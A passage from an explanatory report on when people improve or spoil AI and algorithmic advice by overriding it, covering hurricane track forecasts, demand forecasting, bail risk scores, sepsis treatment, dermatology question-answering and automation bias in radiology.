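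When staff cut an order for a product that had recently run out, it ran out again about 37% of the time, compared with 15% after other cuts. Much of that gap exists because products that have just run out tend to run out again anyway, but the cuts made this more likely.

The researchers then took 842 cuts from two other stores, 154 of which had led to an empty shelf, and worked out what would have happened under three rules:

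| Rule | Cuts blocked | Shortages prevented | Extra profit from sales | Extra cost of holding stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block cuts smaller than average | 549 | 111 | 0.60% | 4.10% |
| Block cuts larger than average | 293 | 43 | 1.34% | 3.58% |
| Block cuts after a recent shortage | 128 | 51 | 1.05% | 1.02% |

Each percentage point of profit was worth about four times as much as a percentage point of holding cost. At that ratio, blocking small cuts would have lost money even though it would have prevented most of the shortages, because four out of five of the blocked cuts had done no harm and had saved the shop some stock. Blocking cuts after a recent shortage was the most profitable rule, because it blocked the fewest cuts and was right in 40% of cases.

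These results come from simulations that assume staff wouldn't respond to a blocked cut in other ways, such as by reducing the next order. They also concern perishable food, where a small cut can prevent waste, so they don't refute the case against small changes to forecasts for cleaning products. But they show that the size of a change is a crude sign of whether it is a mistake. A rule aimed at a known error can do better, if the company has evaluated enough past overrides to know which errors its staff make.

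## Do weather and event forecasters still add to the models?

Hurricane forecasters adjust computer forecasts much as sales planners do, but they publish every forecast and later score it against what the storm did. The National Hurricane Center in Miami, which forecasts storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific for the US government, also scores the models its forecasters use. For years the forecasters were more accurate than any single model. In 2025 and 2026, an AI model from Google DeepMind predicted storms' paths more accurately than the forecasters did.

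### How the center makes a forecast

During a storm, the center issues an official forecast every six hours. It gives the storm's position (its track) and maximum wind speed (its intensity) at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead.

*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the models available to forecasters. Dynamical models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. Statistical models rely on how past storms behaved. Consensus aids combine several models, sometimes by simple averaging. One of the best, the corrected consensus, weights each model by its past performance and tries to remove its usual biases. AI models learn from decades of weather data and run much faster than dynamical models.

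Some of this guidance arrives too late. The forecast based on noon data goes out at 3 p.m., but the main American model doesn't finish its noon run until about 4 p.m. Forecasters therefore take its 6 a.m. run and shift the whole track so that the predicted noon position matches the storm's actual position.

A specialist then decides which models best capture the storm and blends them. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that a single model can "wildly flip" its projection from one run to the next. The specialist also has live aircraft and satellite data on the storm's structure.

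Forecasts are scored against the "best track", the center's own reconstruction of where each storm went and how strong it was. The center's staff smooth out small wobbles, which can shift a recorded position by 5 to 10 miles. That matters a little for a 12-hour forecast, which is typically off by about 23 miles (20 nautical miles), and hardly at all for a five-day one.

### The record before AI models

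The National Hurricane Center's Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every range in 2024, the last season before the center used the new AI models (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*). Models had been improving too, so the records don't show how much the forecasters added.

Cangialosi and colleagues measure a forecast's skill as the percentage by which its error is smaller than that of a simple formula that uses only the storm's current motion and how storms usually move. Over 2023–25 in the Atlantic, the best conventional model, the European one, had about 5% less skill than the official track forecast at most ranges. The best consensus aids, which blend several models, had about the same skill on average as the official forecast.

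The official track, however, changed less from one forecast to the next than the American, European and British models or the consensus aids it was compared with. People deciding whether to evacuate a city can plan more easily around a forecast that doesn't swing back and forth.

Forecasters also predicted intensity well, particularly during rapid intensification, when a storm's winds rise by at least 30 knots (35 mph) within a day. These episodes are among the hardest things to predict. In 2023–25, the official forecasts caught more of them than the models available at the time, and did better on a score that penalises both false alarms and misses.

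### DeepMind takes the lead on track

The center began using AI models in late June 2025. This table compares average track errors that season, in nautical miles, for forecasts where both the official track and DeepMind's were available:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
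| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues say that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the center in the Atlantic at up to 72 hours, but its errors were 15–18% smaller than the center's between 24 and 72 hours. In the Pacific, its errors were 27% smaller at four days. No other single model beat the official track forecast at any range in either ocean.

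These averages rest on fewer independent cases than they seem to, because forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same way. The Atlantic had only 59 five-day forecasts, all from storms that lasted long enough to be scored, so the small official lead there at five days could easily be chance.

Wallace Hogsett, then the National Hurricane Center's science officer, said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast beats any individual model. The multi-year record against conventional models supports this, but the center's 2025 figures for track forecasts contradict it.

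The gap remained in 2026. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. Through 6 September, DeepMind's track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were better than the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. DeepMind was still ahead in mid-October, according to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026).

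Those figures are preliminary. The center published its last two verification reports in the spring after each season, so its final figures for 2026 will probably appear in spring 2027. They will provide little evidence about Atlantic hurricane forecasts, because the Atlantic had only ten named storms, one of which became a hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026).

DeepMind's lead doesn't extend to intensity. In the Atlantic in 2025, its average error was within 1.5 knots of the official forecast's at every range. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters did better throughout, with an average error of 10.5 knots three days ahead, against DeepMind's 12.9. In the 2026 figures, DeepMind roughly matched the forecasters, and the corrected consensus did best.

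Other AI models can be much worse. The European Centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but a formula based on past storms would have predicted intensity better, Local 10 reports. A forecaster who trusted AI models in general would have made serious mistakes, so knowing which model to trust for which question is a useful skill.

### How far did forecasters follow it?

The National Hurricane Center's forecasters were quick to use DeepMind's model. In an August 2026 bulletin on Tropical Storm Iselle, they placed their forecast track closest to those of DeepMind and the corrected consensus.

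Before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October 2026, the physics-based models had it landing nearer Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models had it landing further east. On the morning of 7 October, the National Hurricane Center moved its forecast track east, but the track was still west of both DeepMind's forecast and the corrected consensus, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). Early the next day, the forecaster wrote in the center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) that the track relied more on those two, the best performers of the year.

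Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, about 40 hours later. The positions in that bulletin imply a landfall roughly 60 miles further west, on the Alabama coast, which is an ordinary error at that range. Still, Lowry reports that DeepMind's forecast came closest to the landfall point and had the time right to within a few hours three days ahead. So a track nearer to DeepMind's would probably have been better.

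Michael Brennan, director of the National Hurricane Center, told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that the blended official forecast had predicted the strength of Isaias better than DeepMind's model did.

### Why might the official forecast trail its best input?

Part of the explanation is that forecasters have to choose a model before they know the season's results, and in 2025 DeepMind's model had no operational record. Forecasts from some AI models also didn't arrive reliably on time that year, and the center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids only in 2026. Caution was therefore sensible in 2025, but it is harder to justify in 2026 because DeepMind's was the best model the season before.

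Late model runs could explain some of the gap only where an AI model's output failed to reach the forecaster. The center's comparison uses the versions of models that forecasters can get in time, so a delay that leaves the forecaster with older information generally means that an older model run is scored too.

Averaging with weaker models is a more promising explanation. Suppose two models' errors are unrelated, and the weaker model's typical error is *r* times the stronger one's. An equal average of the two has a typical error of

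√(1 + *r*²) ÷ 2

times the stronger model's. That is an improvement only if *r* is below about 1.73. At three days in the Atlantic in 2025, the American model's average error was 1.93 times DeepMind's, so averaging the two equally would have made the forecast about 9% worse. The European model's was 1.54 times DeepMind's, so including it would have helped by about 8%, but only if the two models' errors were unrelated. Models that start from the same observations tend to make some of the same mistakes, and a correlation of just 0.2 would wipe out the gain.

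Forecasters may have given weaker models too much weight, which would fit the Isaias track. But they don't have to weight models equally, and the bulletins describe their weighting only in words, so this is a guess.

The center also gives up some accuracy for consistency, according to Local 10. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's predicted track had by far the smallest errors but shifted back and forth, while the official one moved steadily east. Franklin still thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

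These averages don't show how much accuracy the center loses this way. If a model moves a storm's predicted position by 100 miles and the forecaster moves it by only 50, the official forecast is 50 miles too far back if the shift is real, but 50 miles more accurate than the model if the next run reverses it. Smoothing out random jumps makes a forecast more accurate as well as steadier, which may be why forecasters could be steadier than the conventional models without losing accuracy. If DeepMind's shifts are more often real, smoothing them would lose more accuracy.

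Concern for public safety could also make forecasters reluctant to move a track away from land, since people who have been told they are safe may not have time to evacuate if the storm turns. There is no good evidence that this concern shifted forecast tracks towards land. The official Atlantic forecasts in 2025 tended to put storms too far to the northeast, which for storms off the US east coast usually means further out to sea.

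Season averages show that forecasters' departures from DeepMind made track forecasts worse on balance. The departures could still have helped with particular kinds of storm, as the forecasters' record on rapid intensification suggests for forecasts of strength. Checking this would require comparing the two tracks forecast by forecast to see which was closer when they differed by a lot.

Track error also leaves out much of a forecaster's job, such as deciding where to issue warnings and explaining what wind, rain and storm surge to expect. A model could have a lower track error than forecasters without doing any of that.

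### Forecasting political and economic events

People who forecast elections, wars or inflation can also consult a model, and their forecasts are usually probabilities. Researchers often score these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

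In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. One group's assistant followed the methods of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Another group's assistant was deliberately overconfident and neglected base rates (how often such events usually happen). A control group had an older model that gave no numerical forecasts.

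Both stronger assistants made people 24–28% more accurate than the control group. One question had an outsized effect on the results, and without it the gains were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the flawed one.

It is surprising that the flawed assistant helped so much. People may have corrected its overconfidence, or it may have given them useful facts despite its poor judgement. It may also have forecast better than they did. The experiment compared groups, so it can't show whether people improved the assistant's forecasts when they changed them.

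Combining forecasts by formula is easier to evaluate. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built a system that searched for news and then estimated probabilities. It scored 0.179, where lower is better, while the combined forecast of people on forecasting platforms scored 0.149. A weighted average of the two, with most of the weight on the people's forecast, scored 0.146, so the weaker machine forecast still added a little.

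Another 2024 study, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, tested the reverse case, in which GPT-4 and Claude 2 saw the median human forecast and could then revise their own. Their accuracy improved by 17–28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better still. The models gained less from a second opinion than they could have, as did the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues.

Skilled human forecasters were ahead of language models in 2024 and 2025, but the gap was closing. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) regularly tests language models on new questions, whose answers they can't have learned in training. Superforecasters clearly beat the best model in its first round. In an October 2025 update, they scored 0.081 (lower is better) against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model tested, which is now several generations old. On the organisers' trend line, models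 would catch up around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

The benchmark scores people and models separately, so it can't show whether a superforecaster would improve on a model's probability after seeing it. Of these four studies, only *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* tracked how forecasts changed after one side saw the other's, and in that study the models revised their forecasts after seeing human ones.

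## When does an override correct the AI, and when does it spoil good advice?

Whether an override helps depends mostly on why the person disagrees with the AI. Hurricane forecasters lost accuracy on balance when they departed from DeepMind's storm tracks in 2025, but sales planners often gained some by making large changes to a computer's forecast.

The best reason to override an AI is information it never received. A planner may know about a sales promotion, and radiologists did slightly better when they could read a patient's clinical history. Overriding can also help when a case is unlike those the AI handles well, but only if the person handles it better. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, cites a study of three difficult tasks in which people and AI together did no better than the AI alone on cases unlike its training data.

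An override can only fix a case that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right, so the person's overall accuracy matters less than how many of the AI's errors the person avoids. A doctor who is right in 60 cases out of 100, including 10 that the AI gets wrong, can correct more of its errors than a doctor who is right in 80, including 3 that the AI gets wrong.

Overrides tend to do harm when the disagreement comes from the person's inconsistency, or from evidence the AI has already used, as when a radiologist counts the same shadow twice. They also do harm when the person moves partway towards the AI in every case out of habit.

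### How a less accurate expert can still know something

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use a simple model to show why comparing accuracy isn't enough. Suppose an outcome depends on two things and some luck:

outcome = *X* + *U* + luck

The algorithm has only *X*, so its best forecast is *X*. The expert sees both variables but uses them crudely, adding 1 for each that is above average and subtracting 1 for each that is below. The expert is also inconsistent, which adds some random noise to each of the expert's forecasts.

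Suppose *X* and *U* both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Luck affects both forecasters equally, so we can ignore it. The algorithm's average squared error is then 1, because it misses *U* entirely. The expert's is 0.81 plus the variance of the noise. The expert beats the algorithm if perfectly consistent, but loses to it if the variance of the noise exceeds 0.19. Either way, the expert's forecasts contain information about *U* that an algorithm trained only on *X* can't have.

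Alur and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test, which works like this:

1. Find pairs of patients who are identical on every fact the algorithm uses.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients.
3. Count the errors in the swapped data, and repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.
4. Check how often the swapped decisions were at least as accurate as the real ones.

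If the doctors' decisions depended only on the algorithm's facts and random noise, swapping the decisions for two patients with identical facts would leave accuracy about the same. If the real decisions are more accurate than nearly all the swapped versions, the doctors must have been using other information.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points for facts such as blood pressure, pulse and fainting. Admission counted as the right decision if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this standard.

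| Who decides | Patients admitted | Patients needing admission who got it | Other patients sent home | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score, admitting everyone above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score, admitting everyone above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

Doctors could tell apart some patients whom the score could not, even though a hospital judging by accuracy alone might as well let the score decide. The researchers found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 44 of these pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need admission. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of the 44 pairs, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

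So the doctors had useful information that the score lacked. This may have included whether the patient took blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but don't count towards the score. If a program also had the patient's medication list, doctors might have less to add.

Admission may also have caused some of the outcomes that made admission look right, because a patient in a hospital bed is closer to a specialist who might intervene. The researchers reply that a different doctor usually decides whether to intervene, and that they counted patients who went home and came back. These points reduce the problem but don't remove it.

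The test shows only that experts have something to contribute, which they could still waste by overriding the score in the wrong cases. The test also becomes impractical when an algorithm uses thousands of inputs, such as the pixels of a scan, because no two patients match on all of them. Alur and colleagues note that one can then pair patients by the algorithm's prediction instead, which tests whether the expert adds anything to that algorithm.

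### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

People who know something an algorithm doesn't often use that private information badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong suspected that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's and give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have private information. They call this naïve advice weighting. In an online experiment, participants saw an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for 20 products. They showed this habit, and it raised their prediction error by 20–61%.

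Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 for each of two products. The planner knows about a promotion for the first and expects sales of 200. For the second, the planner has only a hunch that sales will be 140. Actual sales are 200 and 100. A planner who averages the algorithm's forecasts with their own gets 150 and 120, which is 50 too low for the first product and 20 too high for the second.

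The planner should have overridden the algorithm completely on the first product and accepted its forecast on the second, so no fixed weight on the algorithm's forecast would have been right for both.

Some of the harm comes from people redoing the algorithm's work. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking them only how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for what they alone know. Asking only for the adjustment gave more accurate predictions, because people making a complete forecast add random errors when they reprocess data the algorithm already used. In the paper's model, a perfectly consistent forecaster would do equally well either way.

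The participants in these experiments were students and online workers, so the results don't show how common these habits are among professionals. The store managers who departed furthest from automatic orders when the orders were most accurate followed an even worse pattern than giving the orders the same weight every time.

### Adapting weak advice about sepsis

The clearest example of professionals improving on bad advice comes from an experiment on treating sepsis. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first checked where their AI was weak. For each patient, the AI finds the 100 most similar moments in past intensive-care records, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. Because the 100 moments are split among twelve possible treatments, some of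 those death rates must come from very few patients.

Across 6,928 past patients, following the AI's recommendations would apparently have led to better outcomes than the doctors' decisions did. This advantage disappeared for complex patients, such as those with abnormal results in many organ systems, but it varied little with how ill the patient was.

The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex cases each. For each patient, the physicians chose one of 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs to give over the next four hours. Five intensive-care specialists had already rated every option without seeing the AI's advice, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating. Each physician got one of three forms of advice, chosen at random, and judged one case without advice.

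| Advice | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it | Optimal choices they actually made |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |
| None | | 47.1% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by obeying it. They may also have done better than they would have without it, but the difference between 56.3% and 47.1% could be due to chance (*p* = 0.077). The experiment is therefore good evidence that physicians can keep weak advice from worsening their decisions, but only slight evidence that weak advice can improve them.

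Sivaraman and colleagues think the physicians did this by adapting the advice selectively, probably because disagreeing with the AI made them reconsider the case. For example, physicians often accepted the AI's plan for fluids but changed its plan for the drugs. When the advice was poor, 38.8% of those who saw it chose a plan one step away from the AI's, compared with 25.5% of unaided physicians. When the advice was good, 21.3% did so, compared with 48.7% of unaided physicians.

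However, physicians could produce much of this pattern just by moving one step towards the AI's advice. About half of unaided physicians were one step away from the advice when it was good, so that move would put them on the AI's exact plan. Most started further away when the advice was poor, and the same move would put them next to it. Physicians also moved to the AI's exact plan to a similar extent whether the advice was good or poor.

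Moving part of the way worked well here because, when the advice was poor, the plans next to the AI's were much more often optimal than those further away. The experiment had only six cases, so this pattern could easily be specific to them. The AI also performed worse than the physicians on these cases, so we can infer little from the result about overriding an AI that is usually right.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

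Bail hearings provide the closest measurement of override quality in the field. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large American city where judges receive, for each defendant, a risk score for failing to appear in court, another for committing a new crime, and a recommendation to release or detain, which they can override. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

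A judge may override the recommendation because they prefer to be stricter or more lenient in general, or because they disagree about which defendants are risky. Only the second kind of override shows how well the judge predicts. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 of 100 defendants, they estimated how often the 70 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again.

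The judge had detained some of those 70, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the city assigns judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges release far more people than others. The researchers looked at how misconduct among low-scoring defendants changed from strict judges to lenient ones, and extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases them all. Other ways of extending the trend gave similar results.

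On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse judges to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to override the algorithm and detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

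This result may not carry over to doctors and forecasters. The law in that city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, while a doctor can have a good reason to override a correct prediction, such as the patient's wishes or the danger of missing a disease. Doctors can also examine the patient and order more tests, which gives them more chances to get information the software lacks. A sales planner can find out within weeks whether an override worked.

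Two studies cited by Angelova and colleagues still give some reason to expect similar problems in medicine, although both concern written guidelines rather than AI. In a 2021 study of treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. The other study found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, possibly because they know more.

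### What hundreds of experiments add up to

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost no overlap in the studies. The gaps in this table are in standard deviations, and a negative number means that the pair did worse:

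| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) quotes an example from the 2024 analysis in which people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

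*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a big difference that the average hides. In the 2024 analysis, the pair beat the better of the two by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Pairs also tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and to gain when creating content. Accepting or overriding a diagnosis or forecast is a decision, so the loss is the relevant result here.

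The newer analysis used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 54 of the experiments also tested the AI alone. Removing the outliers among them shrank the gap from −0.35 to −0.20, but it was still statistically significant.

Comparing the human-AI pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone is also slightly unfair, because the higher scorer in a given experiment may have been partly lucky. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the pair came out ahead in the same comparison when people were stronger than the AI.

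Human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, but it fits the idea that people add most when they do something the AI doesn't.

### The arithmetic of a stronger AI

In the invented example from the start of this report, the person was right in 80 of 100 cases and the AI in 85. Suppose the AI improves to 95 while the person stays at 80. Now both are right in 77 cases, only the person in 3, only the AI in 18, and neither in 2.

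If *a* is uptake and *r* is resistance, the pair gets 77 + 18*a* + 3*r* cases right. When both are 0.64, about the level in the dermatology study, that comes to 77 + 11.5 + 1.9, or about 90. This is ten more than the person would get right alone and five fewer than the AI would.

| | Earlier AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 85 | 95 |
| Pair, with uptake and resistance of 0.64 | 86 | 90 |
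| Best possible pair | 95 | 98 |
| Overrides that correct the AI | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Overrides that spoil good advice | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Uptake and resistance needed to beat the AI, if equal | 0.60 | 0.86 |

The person tells right advice from wrong equally well in both columns. The overrides become harmful because the AI is wrong in only 3 of 21 disagreements, instead of 10 of 25.

In a disagreement with the stronger AI, the odds that it is wrong are 3 to 18, or 1 to 6. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore override it only for a reason that is more than six times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right. With the earlier AI, the threshold was one and a half times. A vague doubt is unlikely to meet the higher threshold, but learning that a bleeding patient takes a blood thinner missing from the software's records might.

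The example assumes that people treat a stronger AI the same way as a weaker one. They may well accept more of its advice once they see how often it is right, which would raise the pair's score, but they would then probably miss more of its few mistakes. Even someone who never gave up a right answer would need an uptake above 0.83 to beat the AI.

### What this means for very hard diagnoses

The gap between AI and doctors is now much wider than this on some tasks. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians using textbooks and online references got 36% right. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

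Microsoft compared the system with physicians working separately, so these figures don't show how they would do together. One can estimate it by supposing that their mistakes are unrelated, which means that physicians are right equally often whether or not the AI is:

| | Difficult cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right | 53% | 42% |
| Only the physician right | 6% | 9% |
| Pair, with uptake and resistance of 0.64 | 68% | 71% |
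| AI alone | 83% | 80% |
| Uptake and resistance needed to beat the AI, if equal | 0.90 | 0.82 |

On these assumptions, a physician who used the AI's diagnosis would do much better than one working alone but much worse than the AI. If cases that are hard for the AI are usually hard for physicians too, physicians would be able to correct even fewer of its mistakes. At best, they would be right on every difficult case that the AI got wrong, and the pair would score 71%, still well below 83%.

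The estimate is rough because a diagnosis isn't a yes-or-no question. It leaves out the possibility that a physician who saw the AI's reasoning might arrive at a correct diagnosis that neither had come up with alone.

The simulation also removes the best reason for overriding an AI. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the physician or the AI starts with a short summary and has to request every other finding from another AI model. A physician can learn more than the AI by asking better questions, but can't notice that a patient looks frightened or is leaving something out. In the bleeding study, such observations may have let doctors tell apart patients with identical scores.

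Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will independently evaluate the same patients. The researchers could then count how often only the physician is right.

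## Can professionals tell when the AI is wrong?

As an AI improves, fewer of a person's disagreements with it are justified, so it matters more that they can recognise which ones are. Three abilities help with this, and a person can have one without the others. Suppose a dermatologist diagnoses 100 patients and gets 80 right. The first ability is knowing how good they are overall. If they expect to get about 80 right, they have good reason to defer to an AI that gets 95 right. The second is knowing which of their own diagnoses are doubtful, so that they can take the AI's advice on those and keep their own answer on the rest. The third is noticing when the AI is wrong about a particular patient, which, unlike the first two, involves looking critically at the AI's answer.

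### Advice that came with sources

The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on whether professionals can spot AI errors. Their AI, CORA, answers questions by searching a library of clinical guidelines and a textbook, and cites the passages it used. In the experiment it ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic could run on its own computers. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer and sources, and then kept or changed their answer.

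Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. The paper's counts also show who was right before the physicians saw any advice:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right** | 473 | 48 |
| **Physician wrong** | 171 | 44 |

The physicians switched to right advice 64.3% of the time (110 of 171) and to wrong advice 35.4% of the time (17 of 48), so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

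The physicians could not reliably tell when the AI, CORA, was wrong. In the 219 cases where only the physician or only CORA was right, the physicians ended up with the right answer 141 times. They would have been right 171 times if they had always copied CORA. CORA alone answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, about five percentage points more than the physicians did with its help.

Physicians rejected the AI's answer in 92 of those 219 cases, and they were right to do so in only 31. The AI was right in 171 cases and wrong in 48, so physicians would have had to reject its wrong answers at more than 3.6 times the rate of its right ones for most of their rejections to be correct. The actual ratio was 1.8.

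Nobody told them how accurate CORA was or whether any answer had been correct, so the result doesn't mean they were foolish. The resistance figure is also imprecise because it is based on 48 decisions, and the true value could plausibly lie between 51% and 78%.

No group answered the questions twice without the AI, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. Probably little of it did, because the physicians corrected none of the 44 answers that both they and the AI had gotten wrong. A second look may even have made some answers worse. Wrong advice explains only 17 of the 23 right answers the physicians gave up, and the AI had agreed with them on the other six.

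### When a source seems to support the answer

Before making their final choice, the physicians rated whether each cited passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer. The researchers asked them to do this regardless of whether they believed the answer. What the physicians did next depended heavily on the ratings:

| | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage did |
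|---|---|---|
| Uptake of correct advice | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

When a passage seemed to support the AI's answer, physicians switched to that answer 77% of the time if it was right and 65% of the time if it was wrong, which suggests they did little to check it.

In the other column, where CORA's advice had no convincing source, the physicians rejected 92% of the wrong advice but also two thirds of the right advice. CORA was right in 50 of these 75 disagreements, while the physicians got 40 right, so they would have done better by always following it.

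Apparent support from a source passage was a weak sign that the AI was right. Physicians saw such support in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 48% of those where it was wrong. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without answering the question. Chanda and colleagues think such passages may be more dangerous than no source at all, because they make an answer look verifiable.

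The physicians' ratings may not have caused their decisions, though. A physician already half persuaded by the AI's answer may judge the passage generously, so the rating would partly reflect a decision already made. To separate these two effects, the researchers propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely match the topic.

### Planted errors in mammograms

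A good AI is seldom wrong, so experimenters who study how people handle its mistakes often plant them, as Qazi and colleagues did with ChatGPT's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

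| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but still less than half the time. Beginners were also the most likely to follow the AI in rating a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

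The experiment had no unaided readings, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. The setup also encouraged trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the first set served to establish the system's credibility. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time would get ten cases in a row right only about 3% of the time, so a radiologist who had seen it do so had reason to expect a much more accurate tool.

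Other studies also find that experience protects people, though they are small or concern different tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels on brain scans, with and without AI marks. These are the readings of scans on which the AI had raised a false alarm:

| Readers | Called the scan normal without AI | Called it normal with the false alarm |
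|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

With so few readers, one unusually stubborn expert could account for much of the difference between the lower two rows. But the beginners' result is striking because, when working alone, they had done as well as the experts.

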